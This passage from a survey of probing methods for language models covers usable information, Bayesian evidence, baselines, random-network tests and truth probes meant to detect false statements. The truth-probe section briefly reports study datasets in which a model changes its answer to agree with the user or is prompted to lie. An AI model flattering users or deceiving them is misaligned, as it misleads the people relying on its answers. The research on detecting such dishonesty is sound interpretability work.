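The odd ranking led them to call for harder probing tasks. Looking up a word's label in the training data gave 86% accuracy on English parts of speech and 68% on the labels of dependency relations, so a contextual model had limited room to do better. They turned to dependency parsing, in which the probe must find the word that each word depends on. They used a standard parser but removed the part that processes context, so that information about the rest of the sentence had to come from the vectors. The table shows the hypervolumes,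 with accuracy on shuffled labels as the measure of complexity.

| Language | One-hot | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| English | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Finnish | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Marathi | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Turkish | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

BERT now leads clearly in three languages and narrowly in Turkish, but is slightly behind fastText in Marathi. The experiment supports the conclusion that contextual vectors make sentence structure easier to extract, at least in the four languages where BERT leads. But Immer and colleagues point out that harder tasks make it unclear where probing ends and ordinary language processing begins.

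A hypervolume of 0.57 means nothing by itself, because hypervolume depends on the range of complexities on the graph. Two hypervolumes are comparable if they use the same task, range and measure of complexity. *Pareto Probing* acknowledges that the measure of complexity affects what a researcher concludes about a network.

### Usable information

Instead of weighing complexity against accuracy, a researcher can set a limit on complexity in advance. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information for an observer who can use only a certain family of functions. If *V* is the probe family, *T* the tag and *R* the representation, then

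H_V(*T* | *R*) = lowest average of −log₂ *f*[*R*](*T*) for any *f* in *V*,

I_V(*R* → *T*) = H_V(*T*) − H_V(*T* | *R*).

Here *f*[*R*](*T*) is the probability the probe *f* assigns to the correct tag, and H_V(*T*) is the lowest loss a probe in the family can reach without using the vector. The usable information I_V is therefore the number of bits by which the vector reduces this lowest loss. It is never negative, because the definition requires the family to include probes that don't use the vector. If *V* contains every possible function, I_V equals the mutual information.

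Processing can increase usable information, even though it cannot increase mutual information. Suppose that a vector consists of two numbers, *a* and *b*, each independently equally likely to be +1 or −1, and that a word is a noun if they are equal and a verb if they differ. The vector determines the tag, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But the best linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of *a* and *b*, still gives each tag a probability of one half, so the linearly usable information is zero. If the next layer computes *a* × *b*, which is +1 for every noun and −1 for every verb, a linear probe can predict the tag perfectly. The usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays the same.

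Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption, which adds no information to a text but makes far more of its information usable in practice. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the same distinction, between the information present and the information that can be used, to representations that encode a property in a highly nonlinear form.

Pimentel and colleagues found negative gains for BERT over fastText. These would be impossible as mutual information, but they are ordinary differences in usable information. Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the estimation error that shrinks as the number of examples grows and is lower for simpler families. In their example with linear functions, four times as much data halves the limit.

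Conditional probing, which trains one probe on a baseline and another on the baseline and the representation together, estimates the usable information that the representation adds:

I_V(*R* → *T* | *B*) = H_V(*T* | *B*) − H_V(*T* | *B*, *R*),

where *B* is the baseline. Hewitt and colleagues found that it changed the comparison between layers for some properties but not others. For dependency labels in ELMo, subtracting the baseline's score gave 0.99 bits for the first contextual layer and 0.81 for the second, and conditional probing gave 1.00 and 0.87. In RoBERTa, it made no difference to the trends for named entities or sentiment.

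Usable information means more on its own than a code length or a hypervolume. "A linear function of these vectors can remove 3 bits of uncertainty about the tag" is a complete statement about one representation, though it applies only to linear functions and to text of a certain kind. It also doesn't show how the result compares with what the words alone would give. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of function family as a hypothesis about how the model arranges the property. They also point out that usable information doesn't measure how many examples it takes to find the best function, which is the part of ease of extraction that description length captures.

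Even with the same probe family and baseline, a change in the data can look like a change in the representation. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies and probed them for a quantity needed in the calculation. When the test data became noisier, the gain from conditional probing fell from 0.58 to 0.31 (as a share of variance explained), and the largest gain a linear probe could have made from the full input fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The representation supplied about 95% of the possible gain in both cases, so the smaller gain does not show that the representation had become worse.

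Researchers now also use the measure on large language models. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) tracks how much information from the prompt is usable at each layer of models including the Llama series. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes the measure as useful because it puts many kinds of comparison on one scale, in bits.

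### Bayesian evidence

Immer and colleagues return to the trade-off between fit and complexity but let each representation have its own probe. For a representation *R* and a probe design *P*, they calculate

evidence = ∫ p(labels | *R*, θ) p(θ | *P*) dθ.

This is the probability of the correct labels, averaged over all the weights θ that the probe might have had before training. The prior p(θ | *P*) determines how much each setting of the weights counts in the average.

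The average is lower for a probe that is more flexible than necessary. Suppose ten words each have one of two tags, which makes 1,024 possible labelings. A flexible probe that spreads its probability evenly over all of them has evidence of 1/1,024. A more rigid probe that can produce only four labelings, with equal probability, has evidence of 1/4 if the correct labeling is among them. A probe that cannot produce the correct labeling has evidence of zero.

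Taking −log₂ of the evidence gives the length of the message needed to send the labels, which is 10 bits for the flexible probe and 2 bits for the rigid one. Immer and colleagues call evidence and description length equivalent for probabilistic models. The variational code is never shorter than −log₂ of the evidence for the same probe and prior.

For each of 28 tasks, they chose among linear probes and probes with one or two hidden layers, with various penalties on large weights. Random vectors never had higher evidence than pretrained ones. FastText was better than BERT for predicting tense, and better on all the word-level tasks in Turkish. BERT was better for dependency labels in every language they tested, and for grammatical case in every language except Turkish. The best probe for the pretrained vectors on these tasks was usually nonlinear. But even a linear probe on BERT was flexible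 enough to overfit on German parts of speech when the penalty on its weights was too weak.

T5, a transformer from Google, had the highest evidence on every whole-sentence task. But on two of these tasks, answering yes-or-no questions and judging whether one text follows from another, the pretrained vectors were only slightly ahead of random ones, and a ranking alone would not show how small the gap was.

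Evidence is mainly useful for comparing pairs of representation and probe. If one pair has twice the evidence of another on the same labels, it gave those labels twice the probability. A single value mostly reflects how many labels there were and how hard they were to predict. Immer and colleagues write that their method, unlike the Pareto hypervolume, does not depend on a measure of complexity. They don't have to specify one, but their prior serves the same purpose. The method sets the strength of the weight penalties from the data, but the researcher still chooses the form of the prior and which probe designs to include. If the researcher leaves out the best design for one representation, that representation will look worse than it is.

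## The labelled property and others correlated with it

A probe can use anything in the vectors that predicts its labels, and in a given dataset several properties may predict them equally well. Researchers usually name a probe after its labels, however, so they call a classifier trained on labels for truth a "truth probe" and treat a high score as evidence that the model represents truth.

Suppose a researcher labels sentences for property A, and property B has the same value as A in 95% of them. A probe that detects B perfectly but doesn't detect A will score 95%. Testing on held-out sentences from the same source doesn't reveal the mistake, because A and B agree just as often there. A control task doesn't either, because B may be a real pattern shared by thousands of words, and selectivity would then be high. A comparison with an untrained network shows only that the model learned something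 useful during training, which may have been B.

To find out whether the probe detects A or B, the researcher has to test it on new sentences, including some where the two differ. Suppose the probe detects B, and both properties have two equally common values. Its accuracy at predicting A falls to 50% if the properties differ in half of the new sentences, and to zero if they differ in all of them. A score far below 50% is therefore a strong sign that the probe detects a rival property, because a probe that had found nothing useful would score about 50%.

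### Naming the neighbouring words

A probe trained to predict a grammatical property may instead be relying on the identity of nearby words. Researchers often gave a probe the vector of one word at a time, assuming that it could not work out from a single word how several words are related. They reasoned that if the probe still labeled the relation correctly, the model must have already computed it. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, tested how much information a single vector contains about the rest of the sentence.

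The probes were trained to take one word's vector and identify another word in the sentence, up to three places before or after it. Each probe had a hidden layer of 64 units, was trained on 43,124 examples and chose among 8,282 word types. The table shows results from each model's best layer. BERT's layer 0, like ELMo's input layer, does not use context.

| Word to name (accuracy in %) | BERT, best layer | ELMo, best layer | ELMo, input layer |
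|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | 62.3 (layer 3) | 43.7 | 12.1 |
| Previous word | 51.2 (layer 2) | 43.9 | 11.3 |
| Two places away | 24.2 (layer 6) | 21.5 | 7.6 |
| Three places away | 14.7 (layer 5) | 12.8 | 5.6 |

At BERT's layer 0, accuracy on neighbouring words was between 6% and 12%. It was above zero presumably because some words make their neighbours easy to guess, as "according" does with "to". The 62.3% is high for this task, since the probes could identify even the word itself only about 85% of the time. It also understates the information a tagging probe could use, because predicting "walked" when the next word is "walks" counts as wrong but would be almost as useful for working out the grammar.

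Kunz and Kuhlmann then stated the context-only hypothesis, that a probe learns its task using only the identities of the neighbouring words. They meant it to work like a null hypothesis in statistics, so anyone who claims that a model's vectors contain linguistic structure should first show that the probe used more than this. In their view no earlier study had done so, because neither the usual baselines nor limits on the probe's size and training data can rule out the hypothesis.

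The experiment shows that the vectors contain enough information about neighbouring words to make this explanation possible. It leaves open whether an actual part-of-speech probe relies on that information. Zhang and Bowman had proposed much the same explanation for the high scores of their untrained network, where it is quite convincing because the network had learned no grammar. A trained model may have learned grammar, so either explanation could account for a high score.

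The context-only hypothesis also needs to be more precise, because a sentence's grammar depends on its words, so any probe that predicts grammar uses information about words in some form. The question is whether the model has only recorded the nearby words, leaving the probe to work out the grammar, or has already worked it out. Sentences in which the nearby words are misleading could help to separate these cases. In "The keys to the old cabinet are missing", the subject of "are" is five words back, and a different noun is right before the verb. A probe that relied on a record of nearby words would often choose "cabinet" as the subject. If the probe reliably chose "keys" in many varied sentences like this one, the context-only hypothesis would be much harder to maintain.

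### Does BERT follow the classical pipeline?

Older language-processing software often tagged parts of speech first, then parsed the sentence, and only later analysed its meaning. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) reported in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that BERT's layers follow the same order. Parts of speech came first, then parsing, the recognition of names, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference.

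The poster for *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* lists two ways of locating a task. In the first, the probe receives a weighted average of all the layers and learns the weights during training. The task's "center of gravity" is then

Σ *ℓ* × *s_ℓ*,

where *s_ℓ* is the weight of layer *ℓ* and the weights add up to 1. In the second, the researchers add layers one at a time from the bottom and record how much each improves the score. The "expected layer" is the average layer number, weighted by these improvements.

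Tenney and colleagues concluded that BERT represents the steps of the pipeline. They added that the order holds on average, but that in individual sentences BERT can delay an ambiguous decision or revise a low-level one using higher-level information.

Kunz and Kuhlmann suggested that the order of the tasks could instead reflect how much context each one needs. The most useful information for tagging a word's part of speech is the word itself and the ones beside it, and information about adjacent words peaks at layers 2 and 3. Parsing and semantic tasks need a wider context, and information about words two or three places away peaks at layers 5 and 6. The tasks would then appear in roughly the observed order even if no layer did any tagging or parsing.

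This reading explains the start of the sequence better than the end. Coreference often links expressions that are many words apart, and the probes could identify a word three places away at most 15% of the time, so an exact record of the neighbouring words would help little with that task. But the claim about a pipeline depends on the whole sequence, so Kunz and Kuhlmann's suggestion can weaken it without explaining every task.

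In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined Tenney and colleagues' study and a similar one, and concluded that the separation into stages "lacks conclusive empirical support". They built a probe that also accounts for a word's position in the sentence, the round of training and the random seed, and found stronger regularities than those between layers. They still think that BERT's structure has a linguistic basis, but doubt that a layer's depth is the best way to explain it.

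If the order holds up, the statement "these probes need fewer layers to predict parts of speech than to predict coreference" is compatible with both readings. "BERT tags words before it parses them" is a claim about what the layers do, and the probes could get the same scores even if that claim were false.

### Repeated items in the test data

The pipeline study used edge probing, in which a classifier receives the vectors for one or two stretches of text and labels them or the relation between them. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* examined 17 edge probing datasets covering ten tasks. In almost all of them, many test items also occurred in the training data, so a probe could label those items by memorization.

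The study removed the test items that a classifier could label by looking up the same stretch of text in the training data, then compared trained encoders with untrained copies. The table shows results for BERT with a multilayer probe. The accuracies on all items are calculated from the reported percentage drops and accuracies on the remaining items.

| Task | Items that look-up could solve | Trained BERT: all items | Remaining items | Untrained BERT: all items | Remaining items |
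|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (Penn Treebank) | 97% | 97% | 84% | 83% | 49% |
| Named entities (OntoNotes) | 71% | 89% | 85% | 60% | 39% |
| Type of dependency (Penn Treebank) | 62% | 93% | 87% | 65% | 44% |
| Whether two words are linked (Penn Treebank) | 68% | 90% | 87% | 82% | 80% |

On parts of speech, the gap between the trained and untrained networks grew from 14 points to 35. The probe on the untrained network evidently got much of its score by recognizing repeated words. In 11 of the 17 datasets, accuracy fell further with untrained encoders than with trained ones.

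However, the trained network hardly helped in predicting whether two words are linked at all. A linear probe scored 64.5% with it and 63.1% with the other network. On a dataset of difficult pronouns, a linear probe scored about 50% with either network. The filtered sets are also unusual samples. In the Penn Treebank, filtering left only about 1,600 of the 56,684 test words for part of speech, mostly words that did not appear in the training text.

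The filtered results are good evidence that a probe on trained BERT doesn't depend on having seen the same item before. They are weaker evidence against the context-only hypothesis. A probe can correctly label an unfamiliar word as a noun because "the" comes before it and "is" comes after it, and trained BERT may preserve information about those neighbours in a more usable form than untrained BERT does.

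### Truth and negation

Similar problems arise with probes for truth, which researchers hope to use to detect false statements by language models. These probes usually receive the vector at or near the end of each statement. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's truth probe for LLaMA 30b. They trained it on statements about several topics, such as animals, cities and inventions, and tested it on a topic left out of the training data.

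They then negated some of the test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges in the table cover three late layers.

| Training statements | Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, other topics | Affirmative | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Affirmative, other topics | Negated | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Affirmative, all topics, plus negations from the other of these two topics | Negated | 53–60% | 57–63% |

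About half of the negated statements were true, so five of the six scores in the second row are worse than guessing. The third row is more surprising because its probes were trained on the affirmative version of every test statement, along with hundreds of labeled negations on another topic, and still did only a little better than chance.

If the probes had ignored the word "not" completely, they would have labeled "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true and scored about 18% on negated facts. Their actual accuracy was higher, at 37% to 41%, so they seem to have picked up a mixture of features, some of which changed with the negation. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not more generally.

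They also listed properties that would have produced equally good scores on the original data: being true and free of negation, true and commonly believed, true and easy to check online, or accepted by the scientific community. More varied training data can rule out some of these, but not all, because researchers can only label statements whose truth people can settle, and those tend to be well known and easy to check. The labels can even fit the wrong property better than truth. For example, the dataset includes the statement that humans have five senses, which is commonly believed but not clearly true.

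Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels. The probe is trained to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1 and are far apart. Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b and got an accuracy of 50% to 57%. At one layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.990 and negated ones 0.012, so it was separating statements by whether they were negated rather than by whether they were true.

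They think no refinement of the method can fully solve this. For any property P, the probability that a statement is both true and P, and the probability that it is false or not P, also add up to 1, so consistency alone can't distinguish truth from "true and commonly believed".

### Is the probe, the model or the layer at fault?

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that the failure on negation came from the model rather than the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on every topic with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B, and all six with its instruction-tuned version.

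"Success" here means only that the AUROC was above 0.5, which is a low standard. The AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance level and 0 means the probe ranks every pair wrongly. The trend still suggests that a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

Bao and colleagues also ran a standard control on Llama-3.1-8B. On statements about animals, their probes had an AUROC of 1.0 for the trained model and 0.50 to 0.58 for a copy with random weights. They took this to confirm that training had produced a truth direction. But for two of the six topics, probes on the same trained model did not generalize to negated statements. The control shows that the probe found something the model had learned, but it does not show that this was truth.

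The choice of layer matters too. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onward, the probes separated the true statements from the false ones almost perfectly. But on negated statements, the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, which means they consistently ranked false statements above true ones. Probes at the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

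To explain the reversal, Poulis and colleagues measured two directions in the vectors. The first separates true sentences from false ones, whether affirmative or negated. The second does so for affirmative sentences but swaps true and false for negated ones. At layer 7, the second direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the first for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and after that the first accounted for more. Bao and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B at about this depth, which may be why their results on it were mixed. But the layer doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, since they probed an older model in its last nine layers.

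One of the later probes, trained on counting statements about two cities ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France"), had an AUROC of only 0.57 on similar statements about five cities, although a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. Poulis and colleagues suspect that the model can judge the short list by comparing two facts, without counting. They acknowledge that their probes may still pick up other features correlated with truth.

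### Familiar wording and expected answers

Rewording statements is another way, besides negation, to separate truth from its correlates. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to statements, rearranged their clauses or translated them into French and Spanish. They trained and tested new probes on the altered statements, so a drop in the score could not come from a mismatch between training and test. Before these changes, probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple true-or-false statements. The score fell as the wording became less like the model's training data, and the pattern was similar for all the models and datasets they tested.

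They infer that the models' representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to familiar text. But the heaviest alterations may simply leave the model unable to tell what the statement means. Either way, a good score on cleanly worded statements doesn't show how well a probe will do on other wordings.

Truth also correlates with what the listener expects. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using five types of statement: true by definition, by observation, by logic, in fiction or in ethics. Probes trained on one type worked well on the others, but scored about 0.55, hardly better than chance, on two kinds of lie. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against what the user expected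 and counted as the lie.

A probe trained on this last dataset scored 0.28 on the five ordinary types. We would expect roughly this score from a probe that partly detects truth, because its training labels were reversed relative to truth. In most conversations a true statement is also what the listener expects, so only an artificial dataset like this one shows that a probe for honesty and a probe for truth are different.

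Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it did well on all of them. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that narrower training fails to find it. They are right that poor transfer between datasets doesn't rule out a general direction, but a probe trained on everything may also add together several narrower directions, each useful for some of the datasets. Testing the probe further requires finding a kind of falsehood that its training left out.

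### Balancing the labels

A researcher can also try to remove the correlation from the data. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict whether a model had answered a question correctly. In ordinary data, correct answers may be shorter than wrong ones, so a probe can use length to predict correctness. They therefore added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was appropriate. Correct and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so the probe could not predict the label from the answer alone or the added word alone.

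The probes were trained on one set of trivia questions and tested on two others. With Gemma-2-2b-it, the ordinary probe had a slightly higher AUROC than the balanced one on the original questions (0.77 against 0.76), but the balanced probe did better on both new sets (0.74 against 0.65, and 0.65 against 0.54). Across three models, the balanced probes did better in five of the six comparisons on new questions. One would expect this if ordinary probes rely on shortcuts specific to one dataset. But the two kinds of probe also use the vector at different positions, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

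A balanced probe can beat chance by using a property correlated with correctness, such as answer length, so Bhandari and colleagues go too far in claiming that it must use the model's own representation of whether the answer is correct. Suppose that 70% of short answers are correct and 70% of long ones are wrong. A probe could predict that the added word is appropriate whenever a short answer comes with "True" or a long one with "False", and it would be right 70% of the time. Balancing makes answer length harder to use, because the probe has to combine it with the added word, but Bhandari and colleagues' multilayer probes can do this.

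### What an indirect indicator can support

*Representation in large language models* defends probes like Levinstein and Herrmann's on the grounds that they still reveal correlational information about truth. It argues that "not all correlations are spurious" and draws a comparison with V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Activity in V1 directly indicates patterns of light on the retina, yet the brain processes it as information about objects.

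The reply is correct about statements like those on which the probe succeeded, but the amount of information depends on which statements are included. Suppose a feature of the vectors shows only whether a sentence would be true with any "not" removed, and is never wrong about this. Suppose also that half of the affirmative statements and half of the negated ones are true. In a set of affirmative statements, the feature carries 1 bit of information about truth, which is the maximum. In a set of negated statements, it also carries 1 bit, because reversing its value gives the right answer. In an equal mixture of the two, it carries none, since half of the sentences with a positive value are true and half are false.

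The comparison with V1 depends on two facts that a probing score doesn't establish. Patterns on the retina reliably indicate objects in the surroundings where animals live, and later areas of the brain use V1's activity to recognize those objects. A truth probe's correlation may hold only in a dataset that a researcher put together, and other experiments are needed to test whether the model uses the feature. For the paper to call an internal state a representation, the state must carry information and play a causal part in the system's behavior, and that behavior must hold up under small changes in conditions.

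The reply therefore supports the claim that the vectors carry information about truth in statements like those tested, but not "the model represents truth" or "we found the truth direction". For the early layers in Poulis and colleagues' study, an accurate sentence would be: "A linear probe trained on affirmative statements about cities ranked true ones above false ones almost perfectly, but reversed the order on negated statements." For a middle layer, the researcher could write that the probe worked on both kinds of statement. That result rules out the presence of "not" as the explanation, but leaves open whether the probe detects truth or, for example, what people commonly believe.

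## Choosing what to compare a probe's score with

Each baseline rules out a different uninteresting explanation for a high score. The table lists the baselines researchers use most often.

| Reference point | Explanation that a clearly higher score rules out | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common label | One label is so common that guessing it works | Any clue in the text |
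| The same probe with shuffled labels | Chance | Any pattern that really predicts the labels |
| A random vector for each word type | Memorizing each word's usual label is enough | Similarities between words, and context |
| Word vectors without context | The word itself is enough | Neighbouring words |
| An untrained network of the same architecture | The architecture preserves the words, and the probe does the rest | Anything that training improved, whether or not it is the property |
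| A classifier on surface features, such as length | Those features are enough | Features that the researcher left out |

### How the floor changes the conclusion

Conneau and colleagues reported several of these floors for each of their ten tasks. The table below shows three of the tasks, in which the probe had to predict the tense of the main verb, sort sentences into 20 classes by their top-level phrases, or detect whether a word had been replaced with one that didn't fit (such as "ploy" with "spoonful").

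| Accuracy in % | Tense | Top-level phrases | Replaced word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority guess | 50.0 | 5.0 | 50.0 |
| Sentence length only | 56.5 | 9.3 | 50.2 |
| Word counts | 77.7 | 41.9 | 38.0 |
| Average of word vectors | 89.1 | 68.1 | 54.2 |
| Untrained recurrent network | 89.2 | 71.8 | 73.3 |
| Network trained to translate into French | 89.5 | 81.9 | 73.2 |

On tense, the translation network scores 39.5 points above a majority guess but only 0.4 above an average of word vectors, which ignores word order. The average does so well because the tense of the main verb was also the most common tense in the sentence in 95.2% of the test sentences. A researcher who compared the network only with a majority guess might conclude that it finds the main verb and records its tense, but these scores don't support that. On top-level phrases, the same network scores 13.8 points above the average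 and 10.1 above the untrained network, so training clearly helped.

The replaced-word task shows why the untrained network is worth including. It scores 73.3%, slightly more than the translation network, so the translation network's 19-point lead over the best simple predictor is not good evidence that learning to translate taught it which words fit together. Conneau and colleagues suspected that something about the architecture was responsible for the untrained network's score, but they could find no clear reason for its mistakes. In a sample of sentences that people had also judged, the probe on the untrained network labeled 83% as modified, although only 52% contained a replacement.

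This "untrained" network had random layers on top of pretrained word vectors, so the comparison shows only what training those layers added.

### Zhang and Bowman's experiment

The table gives the figures behind Zhang and Bowman's finding that untrained networks come close to trained ones when the probe has plenty of labeled data. "Role tags" are the 1,327 tags for a word's role in the sentence structure. The probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units and was trained on all, 10% or 1% of the labeled sentences. The trained model is a language model trained on 63 million sentences in both directions, and the trained word vectors are its input layer.

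| Accuracy in % | Part of speech: all data | 10% | 1% | Role tags: all data | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word's most frequent tag | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 |
| Random word vectors | 90.2 | 88.3 | 79.1 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 59.3 |
| Trained word vectors | 90.6 | 90.2 | 89.7 | 72.0 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| Untrained network, first layer | 93.7 | 90.5 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 77.0 | 60.9 |
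| Trained language model, better layer | 96.9 | 96.1 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 83.9 |

(The figures for random vectors and the untrained network come from one of two random starts. The other differs by at most 1.1 points.)

When the probe is trained on all the data, random word vectors do as well as a table of each word's most frequent tag, because the probe can memorize a tag for each vector. Trained word vectors do hardly better. With 1% of the data, a few hundred sentences, trained vectors are 10.6 points ahead of random ones on part of speech. Similar words probably have similar trained vectors, so the probe can tag words it never saw in training.

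Cutting the data to 1% widens the language model's lead over the untrained network from 3.2 points to 20.3 on part of speech, and from 7.7 to 23.0 on the role tags. With that little data, the untrained network does worse on part of speech than its own random word vectors, probably because mixing in the neighbouring words makes each word harder to recognize.

Whether a small training set reveals what a model has learned depends on the baseline. The language model's lead over its own word vectors shrinks when the probe has less data, from 6.3 to 5.1 points on part of speech and from 21.1 to 16.4 on the role tags. Kunz and Kuhlmann found a more extreme case in BERT. When a probe had to label the grammatical relation between two words, the uncontextualized layer beat layer 6 until the probe had more than 1,024 training examples. They suggest that words are easier to recognize in the uncontextualized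 layer, so the probe quickly learns simple rules such as what "the" does.

The length of the vectors can also affect a probe's score. ELMo's word vectors are half as long as its contextual ones, and in the same study they scored lower than the first contextual layer at every training set size. When Kunz and Kuhlmann joined each word vector to a copy of itself, which adds no information, the word vectors scored higher than the contextual layer with up to 2,048 training examples. With all the data, their accuracy hardly changed (72.7% and 72.9%, against 85.7% for the contextual layer). A baseline should therefore have vectors of the same length as the representation, especially when training data are scarce.

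Comparing a contextual model with word vectors can also show that context matters more for some properties than others. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) probed four contextual models. The models did well on syntax, but on tasks about meaning they improved comparatively little over a non-contextual baseline.

### What untrained networks can and can't explain

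Zhang and Bowman suggested that the probe on the untrained network memorizes combinations of neighbouring words. To test this, they trained probes to predict a nearby word from a single vector, choosing among about 1,000 words. Probes on the untrained networks did better than those on any trained network. They concluded that the trained networks' better tagging must come from real syntactic features, since their vectors contain less exact information about neighbouring words.

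This is a good argument against the explanation that only the exact identity of the neighbours matters, because the untrained network should then have been the better tagger. But the result doesn't show that the extra features are syntactic. Training might, for example, make the network represent similar neighbours alike, which would make it harder to identify a particular neighbour but easier to tag the word in the middle.

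Untrained networks can also help check claims about layers. In most of the trained networks in this study, the first layer gave better part-of-speech accuracy than the second. In one translation network, the scores were 95.8% and 92.9%. Zhang and Bowman attribute this order to the architecture because the untrained network has the same pattern, with 93.7% and 90.5%. The order therefore doesn't show that the network learned to handle parts of speech early.

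The untrained network has to have the same architecture as the trained one, or the difference in their scores can reflect architecture as well as training. A language model that had read 63 million sentences from left to right scored 84.9% on the role tags, slightly less than the untrained network's 85.4%. But the untrained network reads each sentence in both directions, so its vectors contain information about later words that the left-to-right model doesn't receive. The lower score therefore doesn't mean that training made the model worse than a random one.

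### A baseline with everything except the property

Kunz and Kuhlmann set a much higher standard. They argue that to show that a representation contains some linguistic structure, a researcher would need a baseline identical to the representation except that it lacks that structure. If the probe then did better on the full representation, only the structure could explain the difference.

They reviewed random word vectors, control tasks, uncontextualized vectors and untrained contextual networks, and found that none of them meets this standard. Untrained networks come closest because their vectors at least contain information about the context. But a trained network could still do better for reasons other than the structure:

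- It might compress the context more efficiently.
- It might record different parts of the context.
- It might contain other features that help to predict the labels.

Some researchers think that building the right baseline requires fully understanding the model. This requirement would defeat the purpose of probes, because people use them to study models they don't understand.

The standard is too strict for the relative claim that training made parts of speech easier for a probe to predict, because training could have done this through any of the three alternatives above. Similarly, a drug trial can show that a drug works better than a placebo before anyone knows how the drug works.

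Kunz and Kuhlmann would probably accept this. They recommend describing representations as containing features that are "more or less helpful" for learning a task, and limiting conclusions to how easy the task is to learn. They object to inferring "training taught the model syntax" from "training made this easier to predict". The objection is important because many papers make that inference.

It may not be possible to subtract a property in the way they describe. The words of a sentence largely determine their parts of speech, so a vector with no information about parts of speech would also have to lose most of its information about the words. It is more realistic to test rival explanations one at a time, as Zhang and Bowman did with neighbouring words. This never rules out every rival, but it makes the remaining ones more specific.

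### Testing against many random networks

The score from a single untrained network might be unusually high or low. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test that uses many untrained networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had run many tests without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance.

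The paper reports a similar result with a BERT model whose weights are all random. The experiment feeds the model 300 sentences from film reviews and averages each sentence's word vectors at each layer. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlate with whether the review is positive, at the usual 5% significance level. The correction for multiple tests is deliberately left out and, according to the paper, would probably remove these correlations. A simple probe on the same vectors also predicts sentiment better than chance. This is easier to explain than the salmon result, because a random network still gives "wonderful" and "dreadful" different vectors.

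The harder cases are those in which a probe on a *trained* model does far better than chance but not much better than it would on a random network. The paper proposes this test:

1. Train a probe on the real model and record its score.
2. Replace the model's weights with random ones, train a new probe in the same way and record its score.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are *B* scores from random networks.
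4. Count how many of these scores are at least as high as the real model's, and calculate

*p* = (1 + count) / (*B* + 1).

If training made no difference, the real model would be like one more random network, equally likely to take any of the *B* + 1 ranks. A small *p* means that its rank would be surprising in that case. With 20 random networks, *p* is 1/21, or 0.048, if none of them matches the real model, and 2/21, or 0.095, if one does. Twenty is the practical minimum for a 5% threshold. With 100 networks, the smallest possible *p* is 0.0099.

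An appendix applies the test to three kinds of probe, each time with 100 random networks:

- **Sentiment.** Linear probes on BERT, using 1,000 sentences, did much better than guessing at every layer. No layer was significantly better than the random networks. At a 5% threshold, this means that at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as BERT at each layer.
- **Part of speech.** With 500 sentences, all the layers looked good against a majority guess, but only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than the random networks, and by a much smaller margin.
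- **Location of places.** Probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, predicted latitude and longitude from place names. Here the random networks kept the trained word vectors, and only the layers above them were random. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, which fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations.

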